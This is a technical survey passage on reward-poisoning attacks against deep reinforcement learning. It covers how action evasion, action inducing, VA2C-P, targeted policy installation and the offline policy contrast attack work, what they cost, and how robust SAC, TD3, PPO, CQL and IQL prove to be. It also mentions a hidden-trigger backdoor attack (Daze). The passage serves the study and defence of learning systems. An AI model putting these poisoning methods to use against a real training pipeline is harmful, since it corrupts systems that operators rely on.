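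The penalty has to be large enough. In action inducing, the learner ends up near π† only if every policy that departs from it loses more in penalties than it gains in true reward. A policy that can rescue a whole episode with a handful of departures is therefore hard to suppress, because it pays the penalty only a handful of times. When the penalty is large enough and the list of actions is finite, both attacks have the same cost bound:

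C ≤ (1 − p)δT + pT

The first term covers the training runs in which the learner behaves as assumed and strays on a share δ of the steps. The second covers the other runs, in which the attacker might have to change every reward. With δ and p both at 1%, the bound is just under 2% of the steps.

For continuous actions the first term becomes (1 − p)δT/m, where m is the smallest distance between the learner's best remaining action and the edge of the penalised region. This distance can easily be zero, which makes the bound useless. If the penalised region contains the truly best action, the best unpenalised action will often be the nearest one outside, right at the edge. In practice the learner's exploration noise would keep pushing it into the penalised region, and the attacker would have to keep applying the penalty.

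The radii in the experiments are large enough for this to matter. For action evasion in Hopper, Xu and colleagues list a radius of 2, apparently in raw torque units. Hopper's actions form a cube whose corners are 1.73 from the centre. In any state where the random policy calls for torques near zero, the ban would therefore cover every action, and the attack would just subtract a constant from the reward.

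### Results on eight tasks

Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on the four simulated robots and four simpler control problems introduced earlier, using six algorithms in all. They trained the learners for long enough to converge without an attack. All three attacks had the same per-step budget and the same limits on the number of changed steps and the total change per episode, and an attacker who reached a limit had to stop. They tested the learner's policy after every epoch and recorded the highest true return it reached, averaged over 10 runs. This measure favours the learner, because one good epoch is enough to make an attack look like a failure.

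In most cases the learner did about as well under the uniform random attack as with no attack, while action evasion and action inducing usually did serious damage. Their relative strength depended on the combination of task and algorithm. Action evasion was much stronger against DDPG on HalfCheetah, and action inducing was stronger against dueling DQN on MountainCar. An attacker who knows neither the task nor the algorithm can't tell in advance which to use, so the better of the two results overstates what that attacker would achieve in a single attempt.

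Further tests supported the reasoning behind the attacks. On MountainCar, the agents rarely took penalised actions after the first few epochs, as that reasoning predicts. When the researchers removed the limits on C and E and varied the size of the penalty, small penalties had little effect, larger ones did more damage, and beyond some size the damage levelled off, as one would expect if a penalty matters only by changing which policy is best. Action evasion usually became much stronger when π† was a skilled policy instead of a random one, because the ban then fell on actions that mattered. But an attacker who has a skilled policy already knows a good deal about the task, so this version is no longer black-box with respect to the environment.

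The attack also failed in some cases, notably against dueling DQN on LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that the learner may not have met their efficiency assumption there. The penalty may also have been too small. They allowed 4 points per step, while they put the gap between the best and worst returns at 1,200 points, and by their theorems the attack is guaranteed to work only if the penalty outweighs the gain from ignoring it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

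### VA2C-P and the stability radius

The main rival attack, VA2C-P (Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison), instead looks for moments when the learner is easy to influence. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) introduced it for on-policy learners such as PPO. The attacker sees each batch of data before the learner updates on it, but can poison only some batches and make only a limited total change to each. The attack can alter states, actions or rewards.

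To decide when to strike, Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of a single update. It is the smallest amount of poison that makes the learner's next policy differ from the one it would otherwise have learned by more than a set amount δ, measured in the state where the two differ most. A small radius means a fragile update. If the poison is smaller than the radius, the resulting loss of value is at most of the order of

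δ² · γ/(1 − γ)² · (largest advantage)

With γ = 0.99, the middle factor is 9,900, so the guarantee means little unless δ is very small. The stability radius depends on the current policy and the data in the batch as well as on the algorithm, so PPO's radius changes at every update.

The attacker can't know future batches, so VA2C-P uses a running comparison:

1. It trains its own value network, the adversarial critic, on the true data. The learner's own value network sees only poisoned data, so the attacker's estimates are better.
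2. It uses these estimates to find the change to the current batch that would make the next policy as bad as possible.
3. It computes the next policy with and without the change and measures how far apart they are.
4. It poisons the batch if the difference is large compared with those in earlier batches. With 30 attacks left and 100 batches to go, for instance, the difference must be in the top 30% so far.

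An attacker who can't see the learner's weights trains an imitation of the learner on the same data. The attacker still has to know the learning algorithm to compute the imitation's updates.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack, VA2C-P, on PPO and three other policy-gradient learners in five tasks, including Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, with 10 random seeds. It lowered the learners' returns more than random changes did, and random changes sometimes improved performance. In almost all cases, VA2C-P also lowered returns more than a version that chose its batches at random, so the timing helped. The attack was weaker, but still effective, when the attacker had to imitate the learner.

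Xu and colleagues compared VA2C-P with action evasion against PPO on Swimmer. They used Sun and colleagues' code, chose the version of VA2C-P that is given the learner's algorithm but not its weights, and held action evasion to the same limits as VA2C-P. In each of 10 runs, they trained PPO for 600 episodes of 1,000 steps and measured the average return over all of training.

| Attack | Average training return |
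| --- | --- |
| None | 30.07 |
| VA2C-P | 25.49 |
| Action evasion, random π† | 14.75 |
| Action evasion, medium-skilled π† | 7.08 |
| Action evasion, expert π† | −2.16 |

With a random π†, action evasion cut the return by about half, while VA2C-P cut it by 15%. Action evasion also took 135.7 seconds to compute, compared with 7,049.5 for VA2C-P. One likely reason for the difference in damage is that VA2C-P plans only one update ahead, while action evasion's fixed penalty pushes in the same direction throughout training.

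The comparison is weaker evidence about poisoning on a small budget, because the budget was very large for this task. The attacker could change rewards by a root-mean-square of 1 per step, while the best Swimmer policies earn about 0.12 per step by Xu and colleagues' figures. The attacker also seems to have been free to poison every batch, in which case VA2C-P's method of picking fragile updates made no difference. Even without an attack, PPO learned less well in this code than in Xu and colleagues' main experiments, which they attribute to differences in implementation.

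### Installing a chosen policy

A random target policy will do for an attacker who only wants bad performance. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to attackers who want a particular policy. Their adaptive target attack subtracts an amount proportional to the distance from the target action:

poisoned reward = true reward − Δ · d(a, π†(s))

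The penalty depends only on the state and the action, not on what the learner has learned so far, so despite its name, the attack isn't adaptive in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

If the penalty starts abruptly at the edge of a tolerated region, a learner can settle just inside that region, as far from the target as the attacker tolerates. If the attacker shrinks the region, the learner has trouble finding it at all. The sloping penalty avoids this by guiding the learner towards the target from anywhere. In a one-step task, it makes the target the best action as long as the penalty rises faster than the true reward. Xu and Singh prove that among fixed reward functions whose changes stay within Δ times the distance, the sloping penalty gives the target policy the greatest possible lead over any alternative. Under a similar efficiency assumption, the learner's average distance from the target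 is at most δ + p, and the attacker changes the rewards by at most (δ + p)TΔ in total.

They tested it against random, medium-skilled and expert target policies. An attacker who wants a certain behaviour, and also wants the operator to see good returns, has reason to choose a skilled target. The table gives some of their results. Distances run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over all of training. The last column is the total cost divided by the number of steps.

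| Task and learner | Target | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average change per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | Expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
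| Walker2d, SAC | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

The attack brought the learner closer to the target in every case, but not always with small changes to the reward. In Acrobot, where the agent loses 1 point per step, an average change of 0.10 is small. The expert policy earns about 3.6 points per step in Hopper and about 4.6 in Walker2d. On both robots the attacker's average change was larger than the reward, and in Walker2d it was twice as large. The learners there also stayed well away from the target, at average distances of 0.21 and 0.30 respectively. Since the size of the change is proportional to that distance, the attacker never reached the stage where the changes shrink to almost nothing.

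Xu and Singh also ran tests on MountainCar and HalfCheetah in which the attacker had a fixed budget for changing rewards and had to stop once it was used up. They compared their adaptive target attack with a greedy one that rewards target actions and penalises all others. The greedy attack changes the reward at every step, so its budget runs out early, and the learner then receives true rewards that contradict what it has learned. The adaptive target attack's budget lasted longer. After it ran out, the learner moved away from the target only slowly, because it seldom tried the actions whose true rewards would have shown that it had been misled.

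On Swimmer with PPO, Xu and Singh tested attacks that tried to install a policy that always output the same action. They found their attack about as effective as VA2C-P and about 50 times faster. Action evasion's clear lead in lowering returns on the same task therefore didn't carry over to installing a policy, although Xu and Singh had again modified their attack to fit VA2C-P's limits.

Newer work gives the argument stronger support for some simplified learners. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features of the state and action. Its black-box attacker doesn't know the rewards or transitions. In the first stage of the attack, it feeds the learner artificial rewards that make the target policy look best, and estimates only as much about the environment from the observed transitions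 as it needs to do this. The learner then mostly follows the target policy, which gives the attacker data about that policy. In the second stage, the attacker uses these data to work out how far to lower the rewards of other actions. It returns to true rewards for the target actions, apart from a limited correction for the first stage.

If the first stage takes about √T of the T episodes, the total cost grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The average cost per episode then falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. The proof assumes that the learner explores by being optimistic about what it hasn't tried, and that both stages succeed. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also prove that for some combinations of task and target policy, no cheap attack of this kind exists, even against a learner with low regret. When actions share features, the attacker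 may be unable to make the other actions look worse without also changing the rewards of the target actions.

Other recent attacks do not rely on false rewards alone. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) describes an attack that alters both rewards and transitions without knowing the dynamics, and reports that it installed the target policy in a maze. The Daze attack of Rathbun and colleagues needs no false rewards, because the random movement it imposes is normally worth less than the policy's own actions.

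### Where deep learners break the assumption

Xu and colleagues assume that the learner is efficient in any fixed environment. They trained the learners long enough to converge on the true task, but this doesn't ensure that the same learners converge on the false one. Xu and Singh make the weaker assumption that the learner is efficient in some set of environments and that the attack produces an environment from that set. Their evidence is that the attack worked. This reasonably supports the assumption in the cases they tested, but it can't be used to predict which new combinations of task and algorithm will resist the attack, and any failure can be explained by saying that the environment was outside the set.

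Results for the uniform random attack on HalfCheetah conflict with the theory more directly. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the attack can't change which policy is best, and an efficient learner should end up about as good as before. But with changes on 1% of steps, the return of the best policy DDPG learned was 6,622, compared with 9,341 without an attack, a loss of 29%. For TD3, it was 7,694 compared with 9,610, a loss of 20%. Xu and colleagues tried both adding and subtracting reward and kept the more damaging result, which exaggerates the effect somewhat, and the table gives no spread for these runs. Even so, losses this large are hard to reconcile with near-optimal learning. Each change was 42 points, while the ordinary reward was about 10 per step. A plausible explanation is that the neural networks had trouble fitting such rare, large jumps. If so, the damage came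 from noise, which the argument about false reward functions doesn't cover.

Exploration causes a different problem, because the bound on the share of steps an attacker must poison shrinks only if the learner gradually stops trying penalised actions, and many deep learners never fully stop. An agent that has three actions and chooses at random 10% of the time will keep picking each action on at least 3.3% of steps, however well it has learned. Action evasion then requires poisoning at least 3.3% of steps for as long as the attack lasts, and action inducing, which penalises two of the three actions, requires at least 6.7%. An attacker limited to poisoning 1% of steps will reach that limit before training ends.

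Once the attacker's budget runs out, the learner receives the true rewards again and the guarantee no longer applies. An efficient learner would then discover that the formerly penalised actions are good. If its performance stays low, it either explores too little to notice or keeps training on old poisoned rewards in its replay buffer. Xu and colleagues describe the vulnerability as a failure to try the valuable actions often enough. The attacker therefore benefits from a learner that adapts to its rewards quickly while the penalties last but slowly after they stop. How slowly it adapts then depends on the algorithm's exploration, buffer and update rule, none of which appear in the efficiency assumption.

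## The view that some online algorithms are more robust than others

The argument that attackers can poison any good learner with little corruption holds once their budget is large enough, but it doesn't establish how large that budget must be for a particular algorithm. Two learners that both end up useless at a step budget of 5% might behave very differently at 1%, which would matter to an operator worried about a few malicious users. The algorithms could differ in robustness because they limit their policy updates differently, explore differently, and keep old rewards for different lengths of time.

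### SAC and TD3 on Hopper

The clearest measured difference is between SAC and TD3. Xu and colleagues trained both on Hopper for 600,000 steps, with a per-step budget of 25 points and an episode budget of 2,500. The table gives the highest true return each learner reached, averaged over 10 runs, for step budgets from 0.1% to 2%.

| Attack | Learner | No attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
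| Uniform random | SAC | 3,496 | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| Uniform random | TD3 | 3,502 | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| Action evasion | SAC | 3,496 | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| Action evasion | TD3 | 3,502 | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| Action inducing | SAC | 3,496 | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| Action inducing | TD3 | 3,502 | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

Under action evasion at 1%, SAC kept 64% of its clean return and TD3 kept 5%. At 2%, their returns were only 55 and 23. Hopper gives a point per step just for staying upright, so these returns mean even the best policy fell over almost at once.

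Linear interpolation between neighbouring entries gives a rough estimate of the budget that halves the clean return. For action evasion, it's about 0.7% of steps for TD3 and 1.2% for SAC, so the attacker has to change about 1.7 times as many rewards to do the same damage to SAC. That is a real difference on this task, but SAC isn't immune, since raising the budget from 1% to 2% destroyed its performance as well.

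SAC also did better than TD3 under action inducing, scoring 2,901 against 1,501 at a 2% budget. Both learners did better at 2% than at 1%, although a larger attack budget shouldn't help the learner. Results varied a lot between runs, so the exact scores are less reliable than the finding that SAC did better. SAC beat TD3 under both attacks at every budget from 0.5% up. When Xu and colleagues also flipped the sign of the true reward on up to 1% of steps, TD3 lost 10% of its return and SAC lost none.

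### The minimum over two Q-networks

TD3 and SAC both compute their learning targets from the lower of two Q-networks' estimates, so this feature can't explain why SAC did better than TD3. It could make both more robust than DDPG, which has only one Q-network.

Filtering out overestimates might help against an attacker who adds false bonuses, as long as the two networks' estimates of them differ. But action evasion and action inducing add penalties, and taking the minimum could make the damage worse. Suppose the true value of a state is 100, and after a few rare penalties one network still estimates 100 while the other estimates 75. The minimum passes the full drop of 25 back to earlier states, whereas the average would pass back only 12.5.

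Xu and colleagues' figures for HalfCheetah allow a partial check, with two weak attacks that each changed up to 1% of steps.

| Learner | No attack | Uniform random | Sign flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG | 9,341 | 6,622 (−29%) | 7,463 (−20%) |
| TD3 | 9,610 | 7,694 (−20%) | 7,603 (−21%) |

TD3 did better than DDPG under the random attack but no better under the sign flip, so any protection its second critic gives doesn't extend to all false rewards. TD3 also updates its actor less often than DDPG and smooths its targets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates.

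### Exploration and the entropy bonus

SAC's entropy bonus may better explain the difference on Hopper, because TD3 doesn't have one. TD3 learns a single action for each state and adds random noise to it during training. SAC learns a distribution over actions and earns extra reward for keeping it wide. This could lead SAC to keep trying penalised actions, which uses up the attacker's budget sooner.

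How often the learner takes penalised actions can greatly affect how long the budget lasts. A step budget of 1% allows 6,000 changes in 600,000 steps. If the learner takes penalised actions on 1% of its steps, the budget lasts until the end of training. If it takes them on 5%, the budget runs out after 120,000 steps, and the learner gets true rewards for the remaining 480,000. Doubling the budget to 2% would extend that attack to 240,000 steps. This would produce a difference in the budget an attack needs, like the one on Hopper.

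While the attack lasts, though, extra exploration only repeats the false lesson, because every visit to a penalised action brings another penalty. The entropy bonus is also small compared with the penalties. With a short list of actions, the ideal SAC policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(s, a)/α)

where α is the coefficient that sets how much randomness counts. Suppose α is 0.2. An action whose value is 0.1 below the best of two then gets chosen 38% of the time, and one that is 1 point worse gets chosen 0.7% of the time. If the attacker takes 25 points off an action that was 1 point better, it ends up 24 points worse, and the ideal policy would essentially never choose it again. The bonus keeps SAC trying actions that look slightly worse, not actions that look terrible.

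Sun and colleagues describe a similar effect in an attack on states. They adapted a method, designed for DQN, that alters the agent's input just enough to rank the target action above the others. A DQN then takes that action every time. A policy-gradient learner might give it a probability of 51% and choose another action 49% of the time, and the method mostly failed against such learners. Randomness helped there because the attack put the target action only slightly ahead. A 25-point penalty on a robot that earns about 3.5 points per step is a much stronger intervention.

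SAC may benefit more before its Q-networks have learned the penalties, when it still tries a wide range of actions. With continuous actions, its policy can also settle just outside the penalised region and keep trying actions inside it. Once the penalties stop, true rewards from the edge of the region could gradually draw the policy back in. TD3's noise can have the same effect, so the difference would depend on how widely each learner explores. Xu and colleagues counted visits to penalised actions on MountainCar, which has only a few discrete actions, but not on Hopper, so exploration is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for this result. They see exploration as a promising route to a defence in which the learner treats possible corruption as extra uncertainty and therefore keeps trying valuable actions.

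### How often a learner reuses a false reward

Replay is the most obvious reason to expect off-policy learners to be more fragile than PPO. Xu and colleagues based their learners on OpenAI's Spinning Up code. If they kept its default settings for TD3, the learner drew 100 stored transitions per step and nothing left the buffer in 600,000 steps. At step t, each stored transition has a chance of about 1/t of being any one of the 100 draws, so a transition from step k comes up about

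100 · (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/T) ≈ 100 · ln(T/k)

times by the end of training. For a reward from step 10,000, that is 100 · ln 60, or about 409 times. A reward from step 540,000 comes up only about 11 times. PPO usually makes several passes over each batch and then discards it. With ten passes, it would use every reward ten times.

These counts make replay look worse than it is. Each TD3 update averages over 100 transitions, and there are hundreds of thousands of updates, so a single draw has very little influence. In both algorithms, a reward's average share of the total weight over training is one part in 600,000. Replay gives early rewards more of that weight than late ones. A reward from step 10,000 gets about four times the average share, and one from step 540,000 gets about a tenth of it. PPO weights early and late rewards equally if its batches are all the same size and it makes the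 same number of passes over each.

An attacker gains from this when the false rewards come early. Action evasion and action inducing both tend to change many rewards at the start, because the learner hasn't yet learned to avoid the penalties. If the learner takes penalised actions on half of its early steps, an attacker with a 1% budget would use up all 6,000 changes in the first 12,000 steps. Half the buffer would be poisoned at that point, a tenth at step 60,000, and 1% at the end, which still puts about one false reward in every batch of 100. PPO would have discarded its last poisoned batch hundreds of thousands of steps before the end, although the policy it learned from that batch could still steer it away from good actions.

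Old rewards also slow recovery. Suppose one action in a one-step decision is truly 1 point better than the alternative, but the buffer holds m samples of it with a penalty of 25 each. After n more samples with true rewards, a network that fits the average estimates the penalty at 25m/(m + n). This falls below 1 only when n is more than 24 times m, so the learner needs more than 24 true rewards for every false one before it rates the action higher again. A full buffer could therefore add to the slow recovery that Xu and Singh saw, because each of the learner's rare attempts at other actions would change its estimates less.

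But replay protects against false rewards that arrive late. If an attacker waits until step 300,000 and then poisons 6,000 steps in a row, the false rewards make up just under 2% of the buffer. PPO would train only on false rewards during those steps. Attackers who need to see a whole batch before they change it also can't target replay learners that update after every step. Xu and colleagues describe this limitation of VA2C-P, the attack that picks out fragile updates.

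SAC and TD3 both use replay, so their results on Hopper can't show whether replay makes an algorithm more or less robust. A direct test would run the same attack on TD3 with replay buffers of different sizes. Xu and colleagues instead varied the attacker's settings, such as the penalty, the radius and the episode budget.

### Clipped updates

For each action in a batch, PPO compares the new probability with the old one. Writing ρ for their ratio and A for the estimated advantage, it maximises the average of

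min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, an action with a negative advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has fallen to 80% of the old value. It makes no difference to this limit whether the attacker subtracted 5 points or 500. In a Q-network that minimises squared error, by contrast, an error of 500 pulls on the weights a hundred times as hard as an error of 5. Clipping should therefore help most against a few enormous changes.

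Clipping helps much less against a modest penalty repeated in every batch. If each batch cuts an action's probability by the full 20% that the clip allows, ten batches leave 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the original probability, and twenty leave about 1%. A run of 600,000 steps with 4,000 steps per batch has 150 batches, so the clip would delay the attack for only about twenty of them, or the first 13% of training. The clip also doesn't strictly limit how far each action's probability can move, because all actions share the same network and updates for one can shift the probability of another.

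Rescaling the advantages, which many PPO implementations do, has mixed effects too. Suppose the true advantages in a batch have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker subtracts 25 from 1% of them. The standard deviation rises to about 2.7. After rescaling, the poisoned advantages are at about −9 instead of −25, so each counts for less, but the genuine differences between actions shrink by a factor of 2.7 as well. (In practice a false reward also affects the advantages of the steps before it, so it would distort more than 1% of them.)

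Sun and colleagues' experiments come close to testing whether clipping protects a learner. Their four learners were PPO, vanilla policy gradient, A2C and ACKTR. Vanilla policy gradient has no clip, and neither does A2C, which adds a value network to judge actions. ACKTR limits how far each update can move the policy, as TRPO does. If clipping or similar limits gave much protection, PPO and ACKTR should have lost less than the other two. But Sun and colleagues discuss the results as a comparison of attacks and do not say which learner held up best.

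Even a clear ranking would be hard to interpret. VA2C-P calculates its changes from the learner's own update rule, so each learner faces a different attack, and one might lose less only because VA2C-P is worse at finding harmful changes for it. The stability radius was meant to allow comparisons between algorithms, but the attack uses it only to compare updates of the same learner.

### Comparisons across tasks and families

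If SAC's design makes it more robust than TD3, it should also withstand attacks better on other robots. The average returns that Xu and colleagues tabulate don't show whether it does, because they compare SAC with TD3 only on Hopper. The HalfCheetah returns cover only DDPG and TD3, under the two weak attacks.

The experiments also do not allow a ranking of DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on each robot. Each robot seems to have been paired with the learners that did best on it without an attack: TD3 and SAC for Hopper and Walker2d, DDPG and PPO for Swimmer, and DDPG with either SAC or TD3 for HalfCheetah. PPO was therefore never tested on the same robot as TD3 or SAC, so there is no ranking of all four to check for stability. PPO's success against one attack was also a poor predictor of how it would do against another. In one round of these tests, action inducing failed against PPO on Swimmer, but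 in the comparison with VA2C-P, action evasion halved PPO's return on Swimmer, though with a much larger budget and a different implementation of PPO.

*Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025) again reports successful targeted attacks on a range of tasks and algorithms. This strengthens the case that deep learners in general are vulnerable, but it doesn't show which are more vulnerable. The experiments used one learner per task, so a difference between two results could come from the task or from the learner.

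Rathbun and colleagues did recently use the same attack on both families. They ran Daze, their hidden-trigger attack through a malicious simulator, against TD3 as well as PPO. It succeeded against TD3 nearly 100% of the time on all three robot tasks, with no loss of ordinary return. Against PPO, its success rate was slightly above 90% on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that TD3 learns what the attacker wants more easily because it estimates the value of the next state directly. Once it has learned that losing control of the robot leads to low returns, it gives a lower value to any action that has this result. PPO relies more on observed returns, which are noisier.

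Replay could explain the same result. Daze shows its trigger on only a small share of steps, and TD3 can train on those steps repeatedly, while PPO soon discards them. Either way, the gap between the two learners is small. The low rewards that Daze causes are also true, and TD3 might respond differently to false rewards, which can contradict the data already in its replay buffer.

Xu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested only model-free algorithms, which learn values or policies without learning how the environment works. A model-based learner also learns to predict the next state, and often the reward, and then uses its predictions to plan or train. If it fits the reward predictor to all its past data, an early false reward would stay in that data, much as it does in a replay buffer, and the predictor could also predict false rewards in situations where the attacker never changed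 them.

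## Poisoned data sets: how offline algorithms compare

An offline attacker can study the whole data set before changing anything, and the learner can't collect new data to correct an error. But offline poisoning is harder in one respect. Online attacks work partly by keeping the learner away from good actions, so it collects little data about them, whereas a fixed data set already contains those actions and the states they led to. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, see this as the basic difficulty of misleading an offline learner.

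*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who knows the environment and calculates the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy the only optimal one, by a chosen margin. An attacker who has only the data can't do that. *COPA* (2022), a paper on certified guarantees for offline learners, still called it an open problem to poison a data set without knowing which algorithm will train on it.

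### Pessimism, and three ways of using the rewards

A Q-network trained offline gives unreliable values to actions missing from the data, and nothing corrects the values that are too high by chance. Pessimistic algorithms avoid actions the data do not cover, for instance by giving them deliberately low values. This also limits the attacker, because the learner chooses among behaviours that the data support, whatever the rewards are.

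Offline algorithms differ in how much they rely on bootstrapping, which means learning a value from other estimated values. DQN and TD3 do this when they add γ times the estimated value of the next state to the reward.

CQL (conservative Q-learning) bootstraps in much the same way as SAC, and its policy seeks out actions with high Q-values. The pessimism comes from an extra term in the Q-network's loss:

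log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)

Minimizing this term lowers the values of all actions, the highest ones most, and raises the value of the recorded action. False rewards still spread through the learning targets into these values, which determine the policy.

IQL (implicit Q-learning) also bootstraps, but it never uses the value of an unrecorded action. It moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′) and fits V(s) towards the upper range of the Q-values of recorded actions. It then trains its policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(βA), where A is the action's estimated advantage. With β = 3, a common setting, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets about 4.5 times the weight of an action with zero advantage, and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets about 0.2 times. False rewards can therefore make the policy copy the wrong recorded actions, but they don't train it towards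 unrecorded ones.

Decision Transformer is a sequence model with no Q-function. It learns to predict the next recorded action from recent states and actions and from the return-to-go, which is the total reward from the current step to the end of the episode. To get good behaviour, the operator gives the trained model a high return-to-go as input. A false reward changes the return-to-go of its own step and all earlier steps in the episode by the same amount, and errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum.

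Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards, so reward poisoning can't affect it. This makes it a useful reference point, because any learner that scores lower than behaviour cloning on poisoned data would have done better to ignore the rewards too.

### The policy contrast attack

Xu, Gumaste and Singh assume that whatever algorithm the victim uses will find a policy whose return is within a small δ of the best return achievable by any policy the data support. This is the offline version of the efficiency assumption behind action evasion and action inducing.

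The attack is sure to work if some bad policy looks better than every good one by more than δ. Suppose a good policy has a return of 3,000 and a bad one 500. The attacker has to close a gap of 2,500 and then some, and can do this by raising the apparent return of the bad policy, lowering that of the good one, or both. The policy contrast attack does both:

1. The attacker reverses the sign of every reward in a private copy of the data and trains an offline learner on it. The result is close to the worst policy that the data support.
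2. The attacker trains a learner on the true data to get a good policy, gives a low reward to every recorded action close to that policy's choice, and trains again to find a different good policy. The main experiments repeat this until there are five.
3. In the data meant for the victim, the attacker sets the reward to −Δ₂ wherever the recorded action lies within a distance d of what one of the good policies would do.
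4. Wherever the recorded action lies within d of the bad policy's choice, the attacker adds a bonus to the original reward. The bonus is Δ₁ for an exact match and falls to zero at distance d. If an action is close to both kinds of policy, it gets the bonus and not the penalty.

The attacker needs the full data set and an offline algorithm of their own, but no simulator. In the experiments, the attacker's algorithm always differed from the victim's, so the attack was black-box with respect to the victim's algorithm.

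The per-step budget B was twice the largest absolute reward in the data. The total change to the rewards could be as large as that from reversing the sign of a random 30% of them. Since reversing a reward r changes it by 2|r|, this amounts to 60% of the sum of all absolute rewards. This limit is generous compared with the online tests on Hopper, where a step budget of 1% allowed changes totaling only about 7% of the robot's total reward.

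The data came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline data sets. Its "medium" data come from one moderately skilled policy, "medium-expert" data mix these with an expert's, and "medium-replay" data are the replay buffer an agent filled while training to medium skill. TD3+BC is TD3 with an added term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The table gives scores at the end of training, averaged over five runs and normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. The last two columns are for attacks that Xu, Gumaste and Singh adapted from the earlier online work and that are built around a random policy.

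| Data set and learner | Clean | All rewards reversed | 30% reversed at random | Policy contrast | "Random policy promote" | "Random policy invert" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 13.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 89.0 | 81.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 16.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 88.2 | 97.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 1.1 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.7 | 43.9 |
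| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 67.7 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | −0.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | 60.2 | 37.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 86.1 | 19.2 |

Over the six rows combined, the policy contrast attack removed 32% of the clean score and random reversal removed 15%. Random reversal did most of its damage in the last row and removed only 3.5% over the other five. But the policy contrast attack was the strongest of the limited attacks in only four rows. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, it lowered IQL's score by 6.5 points, while "random policy promote" did almost as much damage as reversing every reward. An algorithm that withstands the policy contrast attack may therefore still fail against another attack with the same budget.

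The column for fully reversed rewards shows how much damage was possible. On Walker2d medium, CQL kept 83% of its score with every reward reversed, probably because data from a single decent policy contain few bad alternatives. The policy contrast attack lowered the score there by only 8.7 points, but that was 62% of the damage from full reversal. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, it lowered the score by 14.8 points, which was 19% of the damage from full reversal.

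The attack became slightly stronger when Xu, Gumaste and Singh reduced the per-step budget B to 1.5 times the largest reward and then to the largest reward itself, because the same total change to the rewards could then cover more transitions. Raising only the bad policy's rewards, or lowering only the good policies' rewards, worked much less well than doing both.

They also trained TD3+BC, CQL, AWAC and ReBRAC (a refinement of TD3+BC) on the same poisoned Hopper medium-expert data. All four lost performance, but AWAC lost much less than the others. Like IQL, AWAC trains its policy to copy recorded actions, with weights that depend on their advantage. IQL wasn't in this comparison, and its results on the other data sets are mixed.

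### Which algorithms withstood corrupted rewards

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared more algorithms, all on the same data sets. They corrupted the states, actions, rewards or next states in 30% of transitions. For rewards, "random" corruption replaced the reward with a number drawn uniformly from −30 to 30, while "adversarial" corruption multiplied it by −1.

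The table averages their reward results over the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. Each score in those averages is itself a mean of four runs. EDAC and MSG are pessimistic methods that train many Q-networks and rely on the low end of their estimates. UWMSG is a version of MSG that gives less weight to uncertain data. SQL, like IQL, imitates the recorded actions, giving some more weight than others.

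| Learner | Random rewards | Reversed rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust IQL | 70.5 | 65.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| IQL | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| CQL | 57.6 | 38.3 |
| UWMSG | 55.6 | 40.1 |
| SQL | 42.6 | 59.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| MSG | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| EDAC | 15.2 | 39.6 |

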